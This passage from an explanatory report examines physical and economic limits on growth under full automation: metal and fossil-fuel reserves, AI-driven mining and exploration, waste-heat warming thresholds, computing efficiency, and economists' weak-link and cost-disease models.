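| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
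| Carbon | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |

Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves at or before 100 TW. Seawater contains ample iodine, though extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find elsewhere, but Binder thinks engineers could design the light-absorbing layer without it. Tin reserves would run out at about 480 TW, but they may understate how much tin is available, since Skinner thought tin was one of the metals likely to be found in unsuspected kinds of deposit.

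Binder says that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land. That is true if the supply includes the 3.5 billion tonnes in undiscovered deposits, but the 1.5 billion tonnes in the table would run out at 1.7 PW, when panels covered less than a third of the land. Most of the design's copper is in cables and converter windings, where aluminium could replace it. The batteries also need nickel, and demand for it would reach the lower bound for nickel resources at about 1.4 PW. Part 4 does not discuss this nickel limit.

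The table counts the metal in the system at one time, but the system lasts only a year, so at 1 PW recyclers would have to recover 884 million tonnes of copper annually. If they lost 1 per cent, replacing the loss would take nearly two-fifths of the world's current mine production of copper. A short-lived design grows faster, but it is a poor choice for conserving scarce metals once growth stops.

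### Oil, gas and coal

Burned fuel cannot be recycled. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Quadrupling this capital stock would mean adding three times as much again. At the same oil use per unit of capital, that would take about 1,500 billion barrels, leaving no oil for driving or other uses.

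The one-third share is Binder's rough estimate, based on investment's share of GDP and an allowance for the extra energy that construction and heavy industry use. It assumes present methods. When a reader pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, Binder agreed that there were many substitutes. The estimate therefore shows that industry would have to stop relying on oil early in the expansion, perhaps within two doublings, but not that growth would stop.

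Gas would last longer, because people have used only 16 per cent of the recoverable total. About 790 trillion cubic metres remain, and building a tenfold capital stock would take about 675 trillion. Recoverable coal exceeds 10,000 billion tonnes, of which building the present capital stock took about 130 billion. Mining it would become harder as the shallow seams ran out. Coal costs $11 a ton to produce from surface mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin, but more than $60 from underground mines in Appalachia. Climate damage, however, would limit coal use long before supply did (see the previous section).

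Switching to solar electricity avoids the fuel limit but, as the previous section described, cuts the maximum growth rate by more than half with present equipment. Part 1 separately calculates that growth would also be slower with grids of solar, wind and batteries, although the gap narrows if equipment costs fall as forecasters expect. An electric motor needs about a third as much energy as the engine it replaces, so giving up fossil fuels would raise electricity demand by only 42 per cent. Part 1 probably assumes too little storage. A reader objected that four hours of batteries could not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

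### AI in exploration and mining in 2026

Driverless trucks are the most advanced form of automation in mining. In July 2026, surface mines had 5,684 haul trucks that either drove themselves or were ready to, 3,843 of them in China, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) gives 3,832 for July 2025 and a forecast of nearly 5,000 by 2030. The newer count exceeds that forecast, though its definition of an autonomous truck may be looser. GlobalData's *Global Surface Mining Equipment* (2025) counts about 240,000 trucks, excavators, loaders and other large machines in surface mines, including idle ones, so autonomous trucks are still only about 2.4 per cent of the total.

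At the Roy Hill iron mine in Western Australia, 78 driverless trucks have moved 500 million tonnes of material. The first 100 million tonnes took more than three years and the most recent 100 million took five months, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*. Much of the speed-up came from adding trucks, so it does not show how much more each truck carries without a driver. Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck* reports that trucks running Komatsu's driverless system have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes.

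Evidence on safety is weaker. Singh cites a simulation in which the probability of a collision on a morning shift was 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with a fully autonomous fleet. The result depends on assumptions about how rarely autonomous trucks fail, and nobody has confirmed it in a working mine. Automation of maintenance has only begun. In September 2026 the Swedish equipment maker Sandvik showed a cabless concept drill that changes its own bits.

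In exploration, AI chooses where to drill. *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (2025) describes a method in which geologists first write down several explanations of what might lie underground. A search program then plans the sequence of holes, starting with those that would rule out wrong explanations. Later holes measure the size of the deposit and finally its grade.

The most visible recent result comes from Earth AI, a Californian company whose model flagged a copper and gold prospect in New South Wales in January 2026, at a site that earlier explorers had drilled in 1969 and dismissed. The company has since traced copper and gold along about 3 kilometres, according to finanzen.at's *AI strikes copper-gold where explorers gave up in 1969* (2026). It has not yet reported a mineral resource, so nobody knows how much metal is there or whether mining it would be profitable.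 Earth AI also says that 75 per cent of its exploration succeeds, but hitting metal with a drill is much easier than finding a deposit worth mining. The University of Utah reports the figure alongside experts' doubts about AI in the industry.

Another company, Fleet Space Technologies, tested its model at a copper project in Chile on drill holes the model had not seen. The model's errors in predicting grade were 38 per cent smaller than those of the standard statistical method, according to the company's *AI trained on ten million synthetic Earths outperforms conventional copper estimates* (2026). Such tests can overstate a model's accuracy, because neighbouring holes pass through similar rock. Splitting geological data at random inflates measured performance for this reason, according to *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026). Fleet reports an advantage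 of up to 67 per cent on the deepest holes beyond the known ore, which are a harder test, but this is one company's result at one site.

Finding ore faster has not yet led to faster metal production. KoBold Metals, which uses AI to locate ore, has not brought any mine into production. It bought into the Mingomba copper project in Zambia in December 2022 and began construction in May 2026, before finishing its engineering studies. Miningmx's *KoBold breaks ground on giant Zambia copper mine* (2026) reports that the mine will be about 1,700 metres deep in very wet ground and should eventually produce over 300,000 tonnes a year. Doubling world copper output would take about 77 mines of that size, and a new copper mine now takes about 17 years to develop on average. Robots could shorten the drilling and construction, but even a fully automated economy would have to start many mines long before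 it needed their metal.

### Whether depletion will slow growth

Falling ore grades are a reason for concern. The average grade in Chilean copper mines fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, and the mines' energy use rose by 46 per cent, though higher output may explain some of that rise. Mined copper ore is now close to the average grade of known resources, so miners have less high-grade ore left to select. Skinner argued in 1979 that past success in avoiding shortages was a poor guide to the future, because there had never been a real global shortage of any material for technology to overcome. He expected the first global limits on metals to come during the following century.

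Meinert and colleagues say that every prediction of exhaustion or peak production by a particular date has so far been wrong. They cite the economist Julian Simon, who bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the prices of five metals would not rise over ten years. Simon won, but they acknowledge that he could have lost in another decade. Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. They see no reason for this to change just as robots overtake human workers.

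Faster growth might change this. World copper output has doubled about every 25 years, giving companies time to find deposits and redesign products between doublings. Even lithium output, which has grown nearly fifty-fold since 1994 according to the USGS, took between five and six years for each doubling. Mines and substitutes have never had to keep up with an economy that doubles every year. Full automation would speed up the development of both, but nobody knows by how much.

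Skinner showed that extracting copper from common rock would take enormous amounts of energy, but this limits growth only if the economy still needs new copper once it has to turn to such rock. Industry relies mostly on iron, aluminium and silicon, which face no such barrier. Davidson and Hadshar add that capable robots need not contain scarce metals, since the human body is made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. However, these elements may not be able to replace copper in a transformer or nickel in a battery.

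## How much energy can be used on Earth

Even with a substitute for every scarce metal, an economy would need energy. Its energy use on Earth would have two limits, the supply of sunlight and the amount of heat the planet can shed without dangerous warming. The heat limit restricts the use of fission, and of fusion if engineers can make it work.

### The supply of sunlight

Above the atmosphere, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts. Over the full disc of the Earth, that comes to 174 petawatts (PW), or 174,000 terawatts (TW). This limit is nearly 9,000 times humanity's present energy use of about 20 TW, so use could double about 13 times before reaching it. No other natural energy flow on Earth is nearly as large. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) gives a figure of roughly 10 TW for the heat rising from the Earth's interior.

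Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30 per cent of sunlight, and panels could catch only part of the rest. The solar film described earlier would deliver 6 PW if it covered all land, about eight doublings above today's use. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses a far lower range of 23 to 114 TW, taken from a 2015 study of the potential of solar, wind, hydropower and biomass. The low end is barely above present consumption. The gap between 114 TW and 6 PW is mostly due to land that people want for other purposes, so closing it would depend mostly on permission to use that land. Producing 1 PW would mean covering a sixth of all land with the film.

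### The heat the planet can shed

Engineers often use "waste heat" to mean only the energy that a process fails to use, which is two-thirds of the world's supply according to the Energy Institute's review. The third that is used also becomes heat, so the heat released on Earth depends on the total supply.

Every object radiates energy at a rate that depends on its temperature. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives this rate as σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth's temperature is steady when it radiates as much as it receives:

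σT⁴ = S(1 − A)/4 + Q

S is the sunlight reaching Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the albedo, the share of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. The 4 appears because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the sunlight. Q is the heat that people add per square metre.

With no added heat, the right-hand side is 238 watts and T is 255 K, or −18 °C. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer than that, at 288 K, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the radiation on its way out. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, assume that the atmosphere lets a constant share of the surface's radiation escape. The warming from added heat is then

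ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

For small amounts of heat, this comes to about 0.3 °C for each watt per square metre.

If fission or fusion plants released 1 PW of heat, about 50 times present energy use, this would average 2 watts per square metre over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, compared with 0.04 from all energy use today. The formula gives 0.6 °C of warming.

The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and water. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre. *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter by the UN's climate panel, gives a best estimate of 3 °C for the resulting warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If heat from power plants has the same effect per watt, 1 PW would eventually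 warm the Earth by about 1.5 °C (likely range 1.2 to 2 °C), on top of any warming from carbon dioxide.

The full warming would take centuries because the oceans heat up slowly. Waste heat is also easier to stop than the warming from carbon dioxide, which lasts at least 1,000 years after emissions end. The heating would stop the day the plants shut down, although the oceans would take a long time to cool.

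### Why solar power adds less heat

Most sunlight that falls on bare ground turns into heat. A solar panel converts some of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it, so the total heat on Earth hardly changes. A panel adds heat only if it reflects less sunlight than the ground it covers.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels on a planet with an albedo of 0.3 would add 30 per cent as much heat as fusion plants supplying the same power. But this assumes that the panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. Real panels absorb several watts of sunlight for each watt they deliver, so they would add more heat for the same power.

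A square metre of bright desert might receive an average of 200 watts of sunlight and reflect 35 per cent of it. A solar panel that reflects only 10 per cent would absorb 50 watts more than the sand did. If the panel converts 25 per cent of the incoming sunlight, it also delivers 50 watts of electricity, so each watt of electricity adds a watt of heat to the planet. A nuclear plant adds more, releasing about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On darker ground that reflects 15 per cent, the same panel adds only 0.2 watts of heat per watt of electricity.

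The extra heat absorbed by solar panels matters little for today's solar farms, but it would matter for an economy that covered continents with panels. To deliver 6 PW, the film would have to receive at least 24 PW of sunlight. If it absorbed ten percentage points more of that light than the land beneath it, it would add 2.4 PW of heat, enough for about 3.5 °C of warming with feedbacks. The actual warming would be somewhat lower, because air and clouds would have kept some of the light reflected by bare land from escaping to space. Builders could reduce the effect by covering dark ground or brightening other surfaces.

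Sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth is a different matter. Power beamed down from satellites would add heat just as fusion does.

### How much heat is too much

Researchers have put the heat ceiling anywhere from a few petawatts to several hundred, mainly because they choose different temperatures as the limit.

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy calculates when growing energy use would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. He assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold per century, and adds 33 degrees for greenhouse gases to the temperature in the balance equation. The surface would then reach 100 °C in just over 400 years, at about the time when energy use passes the total sunlight reaching the Earth. Murphy presents this result as absurd to show that such growth has to end, and he expects it to end long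 before the surface gets that hot.

Balbi and Lingam use two lower thresholds. Warming of about 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological models they cite. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet would begin to lose its water to space. They conclude that if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year from its level in around 1800, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. From today's level, the same growth would reach the 6 °C threshold in about 630 years. They also test their formula against climate simulations of the warming from heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gives 0.36 °C, while the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This is a weak test because heat released in one region spreads to others, though they call the agreement good.

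Hein and Rudelle set the limit at 7 °C of total warming, the point at which heat and humidity would start to make parts of the world hardly habitable. If climate policy succeeds, greenhouse gases would cause 2 °C of that warming, and the remaining 5 °C would allow about 7.6 PW of non-solar energy use. If climate policy goes badly, greenhouse gases would cause 5 °C, and the remaining 2 °C would allow about 3 PW. Every degree of warming from carbon dioxide therefore reduces the amount of fusion power that people could later use.

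They then convert energy into GDP using the relationship from 1960 to 2015, when GDP grew roughly as energy use to the power of 1.5. The world economy could reach about 7,000 times its 2017 size in the good case and 1,800 times in the bad one, which would take 447 or 378 years at 2 per cent growth. Without fusion or power from satellites, GDP could reach only 14 or 1.3 times its 2017 level under their low estimates of renewable energy. Their heat formula leaves out feedbacks. Including them would cut the energy allowance by more than half, but the economy would reach its limit only about 60 years sooner.

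In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) check Murphy's threshold against detailed climate models. In those models, 10 to 21 per cent more sunlight is enough to start a runaway greenhouse, in which warming causes more warming until the oceans evaporate. The same amount of extra energy from power plants would be 12 to 26 PW, a twentieth to a tenth of the heat in Murphy's calculation. Because growth is exponential, the time to reach the threshold falls much less, from about 400 years to about 300.

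The table puts these thresholds on one scale. It starts from 20 TW and assumes that none of the energy comes from sunlight.

| Threshold | Heat released | Time at 3% growth | Time at 15% growth | Time if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C of warming, with feedbacks | 1 PW | 130 years | 26 years | 5.6 years |
| 5 °C (Hein and Rudelle, no feedbacks) | 7.6 PW | 198 years | 40 years | 8.6 years |
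| 6 °C (Balbi and Lingam, no feedbacks) | 10 PW | 208 years | 42 years | 9.0 years |
| Runaway greenhouse (Abbot and Malani) | 12–26 PW | 214–239 years | 43–48 years | 9.3–10.3 years |
| 42 °C (Balbi and Lingam, no feedbacks) | 88 PW | 280 years | 56 years | 12.1 years |
| Boiling point (Murphy) | 264 PW | 316 years | 63 years | 13.7 years |
| Boiling point (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 430 PW | 333 years | 67 years | 14.4 years |

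The 3 and 15 per cent growth rates come from Nachtrieb and Smith, who use them to show what AI-driven demand might do. At 15 per cent, the Earth would reach their threshold of 100 °C in 67 years instead of 333. Energy use would reach the sunlight ceiling slightly earlier, after 61 years instead of 303. Serious harm would occur far below 100 °C, and at 15 per cent growth, non-solar energy use would reach 1 PW in only 26 years. Their calculation also omits the greenhouse effect when it sets the starting temperature, so it allows up to twice as much heat as it should, but correcting this would move the 67-year estimate by only three to five years.

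Fuel would not run out in time to prevent the warming. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing all the deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, in the oceans would release 15.8 trillion EJ, enough to supply 1 PW for 500 million years. They also simulate a world in which AI's demand grows by 15 per cent a year and other demand by 2 per cent. Solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and the deuterium lasts until 2200. But the simulation does not include a heat limit, and energy use would pass their own boiling threshold decades before the deuterium ran out. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved off the planet.

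People could offset some waste heat by blocking sunlight, either with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or with mirrors in space. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that mirrors weighing about 10 million tonnes could block 2 per cent of sunlight. They calculate that this would offset about 3.5 PW of extra energy use, but the planet would have reflected 30 per cent of the blocked light anyway, so the right figure is about 2.4 PW. Even blocking all sunlight would offset only about 120 PW. An economy that already used 10 PW and doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than four years.

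Under full automation, the heat ceiling could matter within a decade of the start of yearly doublings if most of the energy came from fission or fusion. Solar power would postpone the problem but require a large share of the world's land.

### Growth in value without growth in energy

The value of what an economy produces can rise while its energy use stays constant. Abbot and Malani find that output per unit of energy grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued while population and energy use stayed constant, income per person could grow by 1.2 per cent a year, about two-thirds of its recent rate. There is an old dispute over whether such growth could continue indefinitely. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* argues that nature's rate of regeneration caps growth, and quotes the economist Robert Solow's contrasting remark that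 the world "can in effect get along without natural resources".

Murphy argues that the economy cannot keep growing indefinitely once physical production stops growing, because of the prices of essentials. Suppose that the production of food, energy and materials stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, while the whole economy keeps growing tenfold per century. Its share would fall to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. These essentials would become almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy thinks this is impossible, since one rich person could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price. The share of income spent on essentials must therefore stop falling at some point, and from then on the rest of the economy can't grow either. Efficiency gains would not help for long, because electric motors have little room left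 to improve and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit.

The economist Noah Smith answered an earlier version of this argument on his blog, Noahpinion. He argued that air is free even though it is essential and finite, and that attempts to buy up a whole market nearly always fail because the price rises as the buyer buys more. He added that virtual goods could keep improving for the people who want them, so average income would still rise even if some people refused them.

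The reply about buying up the market is convincing, but the comparison with air is not. Air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants. In an economy at its energy ceiling, buyers would want more energy than they could get, so the owners of power stations could charge for it.

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else. If the elasticity is above one, growth can continue while energy's share of spending shrinks. If it is below one, energy limits growth, which stops unless people keep finding ways to do more with each joule. Murphy in effect assumes that the elasticity is below one.

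In Abbot and Malani's main model, the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is exactly one, and energy accounts for an estimated 2 per cent of production costs. A 1 per cent rise in overall productivity then lets the economy produce the same output with about 40 per cent less energy, so the results are extremely sensitive to how fast productivity grows. If productivity grows at its historical rate, the economy reaches the heat limit in about 300 years. If new ideas become harder to find as quickly as a median estimate across industries suggests, it reaches the limit in less than 100 years. If they become harder to find only slightly more slowly than the historical trend implies, it never does.

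Abbot and Malani conclude that nobody can yet predict when the limit will apply, and their model supports that. The model is weaker evidence that growth could continue for a millennium, because at the extremes it implies that a steelworks could run on almost no power. Abbot and Malani acknowledge that production formulas of this type break the laws of thermodynamics, but argue that corrected versions would be just as sensitive. They also show that producers have changed their mix of inputs quickly. Since 1960, for example, aluminium use has grown 2.25 per cent a year faster than energy use. This shows that one material can replace another, but the dispute is about whether anything can replace energy.

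Their best argument rests on the difference between GDP and physical output. A new pill that prevents dementia could be worth an enormous amount yet take hardly any more energy to make than an existing pill. Murphy's limits on motors and lamps don't apply to discoveries like that.

Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model economic growth when waste heat damages production. In their model, long-run output grows only as fast as the heat released per unit of output falls. They set that fall at 0.4 per cent a year, about a third of the rate at which energy use per unit of output has been falling. Their dates are less useful. They report 1 to 2 °C of warming from waste heat by 2100, but if energy use grows at 1.5 per cent a year, as they assume, waste heat would reach only 0.13 watts per square metre by then, enough for about 0.1 °C.

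Noah Smith accepts that energy use must eventually stop growing, but sees no reason for economists to care about limits 400 years away. That is reasonable if energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year. If full automation made it double every year, the same limits would be little more than a decade away, and whether economic value can grow without using more energy would become a practical question.

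### Computing as a test case

Computing has more room to grow without extra energy than almost any other industry. Its minimum energy use comes from Landauer's principle: erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

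*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how far chips are from Landauer's limit. It assumes that a simple arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so the limit allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The chips of early 2025 managed about 10¹³, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement, or between 21 and 22 doublings. Only about a 200-fold improvement seems achievable with the present type of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go past Landauer's limit.

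The earlier growth calculations used an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain. A chip from early 2025 would need about 100 watts to match that rate, while the brain uses 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, the same work would take about 30 millionths of a watt.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate that AI computing on Earth could use 300,000 times as much energy as it does now. They multiply a hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in total energy use from solar power. The second factor looks too high because it implies about 60 PW, ten times what the solar film would deliver from all the world's land. With the film's 6 PW instead, AI computing could use about 30,000 times as much energy as it does now. Davidson and colleagues put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and that of all data centres at 1 to 1.5 per cent, so Nachtrieb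 and Smith's figure of 1.5 per cent for AI probably covers all data centres.

AI might also save energy elsewhere. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) suggest that each joule spent on computing could eliminate ten joules of waste, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, but they offer no measurements for that ratio. The savings also cannot exceed the roughly 20 TW that people use now, while the energy used for computing could grow far beyond that.

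For most physical goods, energy efficiency can improve far less than computing's factor of three million. Steelmaking already uses only about twice its thermodynamic minimum energy, so an economy at its energy ceiling could at most about double its output of new steel per joule. It could keep increasing its computation for decades, which might lead to better medicines and designs. How much that added to GDP would depend on what people would pay for it and whether something other than energy ran short first.

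## Tasks and inputs that stay scarce when the rest is automated

Energy is one input that could hold back the rest of an economy, but many economists expect human labour to be the scarcest. They think some tasks will need people long after machines have taken over the others. On this view, full automation would arrive slowly or never, and growth would speed up only gradually.

### Cost disease and weak links

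The argument goes back to the economist William Baumol, who in 1967 described what is now called cost disease. When productivity rises in some industries and stays flat in others, the flat ones become more expensive because they have to match the wages workers could earn elsewhere. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from an American think tank, gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned about $17 an hour plus tips when the average wage in India was $2 to $3. They earn more because the rest of the American economy is more productive, not because they pour coffee six times as fast.

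Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied cost disease to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As machines take over tasks, what they produce becomes cheap and spending shifts to the tasks people still do. Workers can therefore keep a large share of income even when machines do nearly everything. They write, in a passage that FAI quotes, that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Growth could explode only if AI fully automated both production and research.

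In later work, Charles Jones calls the tasks that remain "weak links", and some of the evidence for them comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, according to Jones and Tonetti. This is what one would expect if extra computing can't make up for a shortage of other things.

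### What happens when some tasks become free

How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of one half, tasks combine like the stages of a journey. If a driver spends half an hour on the motorway and half an hour in city traffic, even cutting the motorway time to zero would only double the average speed.

Suppose an economy has two groups of tasks, done in amounts X₁ and X₂, with fixed weights a and b. At an elasticity of one half, output Y follows

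1/Y = a/X₁ + b/X₂

The first group's share of total cost, s, is also its share of the right-hand side. If machines make the first group free and unlimited, a/X₁ falls to zero and (1 − s)/Y is left. Output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any elasticity σ below one, Jones and Tonetti derive the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Cost share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
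|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | no limit |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | no limit |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times | no limit |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times | no limit |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. The second row is a rough guide to what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, assuming such work earns half of all wages.

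The elasticity between tasks matters a great deal, but nobody knows it precisely. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. They cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour of about 0.3 from a review of earlier studies, and 0.4 to 0.7 from newer work. In their model, these estimates are upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. But all the estimates come from economies in which people still did a large part of the work.

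The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so workers whose tasks became free don't move to the remaining tasks and nobody uses the new abundance for research.

### Past automation and a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti use the American record since 1950 to estimate how fast weak links disappear. In their model, firms automate a task as soon as machines become cheaper than workers. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterward because machines improve much faster than people do.

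Official statistics cover output, wages and capital, but not the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given year. By its estimates, the automated share in American private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. On those figures, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks still done by people each year, and machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

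If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, the country would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. This supports the idea of weak links, since improving machines on a fixed set of tasks would have achieved little. However, Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

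Their projection adds a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti found that this would raise output per person 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. They reduced the gains to 3 and 13 per cent in the March draft, and Jones gave them as 4 and 15 per cent in the slides for his May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). All these figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti issued another version of the paper in November.

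In a second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the May slides. In the March draft, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real, but the result shows how strong the feedback becomes once the last weak links are gone.

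In the slower scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 per cent of them to people. People still do many tasks in either case, because automation continues at close to its historical pace. The model therefore predicts slow growth during a slow transition, but the same equations produce explosive growth under full automation.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about dates. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It attributes nearly all of its gap with Jones to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The post expects this around 2030, while Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Its main evidence is AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive tasks, and it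 mostly assumes that this progress will extend to physical work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task together, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where success is most profitable. The criticism is fair, but firms have always had a reason to automate expensive work, and the historical rate already includes their efforts. Research aimed at bottlenecks would raise that rate only if the rewards grew or AI made researchers much more plentiful, and both seem likely under near-full automation.

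Jones does expect large changes eventually. In the journal version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI removed nearly all the weak links. Jones became an Anthropic employee after finishing the paper. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline.

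### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

In the best-known low estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks, as Liang Jie (2026) explains in an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu. For example, a saving of 14 per cent on a little under 5 per cent of tasks gives 0.66 per cent.

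The result is small because both inputs are small. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that the measured savings come mostly from easy tasks, so harder ones should bring smaller savings. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different data and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

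Both calculations leave out anything AI might do that nobody does now, an objection the economist Tyler Cowen makes in Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*. Binder adds that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for a decade. That was a defensible way to estimate the effect of 2023's AI, but three years later the estimate fits even current AI poorly, and it has no bearing on full automation.

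### Bottleneck work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if output cannot grow without limit unless the task also expands or becomes ever more valuable. In his model, AI can do any human task given enough computing power, and it eventually does all the bottleneck work. A person's wage then settles at the cost of the computing that could do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

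Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the assumption that all kinds of work are similarly easy to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, are hard to automate, while chess and algebra, which people find hard, are easier. In the paper's model, machines do the cognitive work but people still do some essential physical task. If cognitive and physical work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of one, and the number of workers and their productivity stay constant, output grows at half the rate of computing. Computing growth of 20 per cent a year would then give output growth of 10 per cent.

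Bara's worked example has machines taking over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The second figure is not a usable forecast. The example appears to treat 10²² operations, roughly what the world's AI chips can do in a second, as their total for a year. Correcting that alone cuts the 92 years to about six. But the example includes only about 500,000 workers. On the corrected figures, replacing the whole American workforce would take about 35 years. The more durable result is that growth would stay tied to the supply of people if there were even one essential task that machines could not do at any price.

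### Whether mines and factories need the missing tasks

Most of these models measure value across the whole economy, including care, teaching and entertainment, but physical output depends on a much narrower set of tasks. Binder replies to the economists that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is "irrelevant" to industrial growth, because mines and steel mills don't use their services as inputs.

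Jones and Tonetti's own examples support this. The tasks they expect people to keep for decades are comforting a patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. An industrial complex could copy itself without the first three. It might need negotiators and would certainly need electricians, though a new factory is easier to wire than an old building.

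Cost disease can also come from people's preferences. Machines can already pour coffee, as FAI points out, but customers with money to spend still pay for a human barista. Such preferences raise prices and lower measured GDP growth, but don't reduce the supply of physical resources such as copper.

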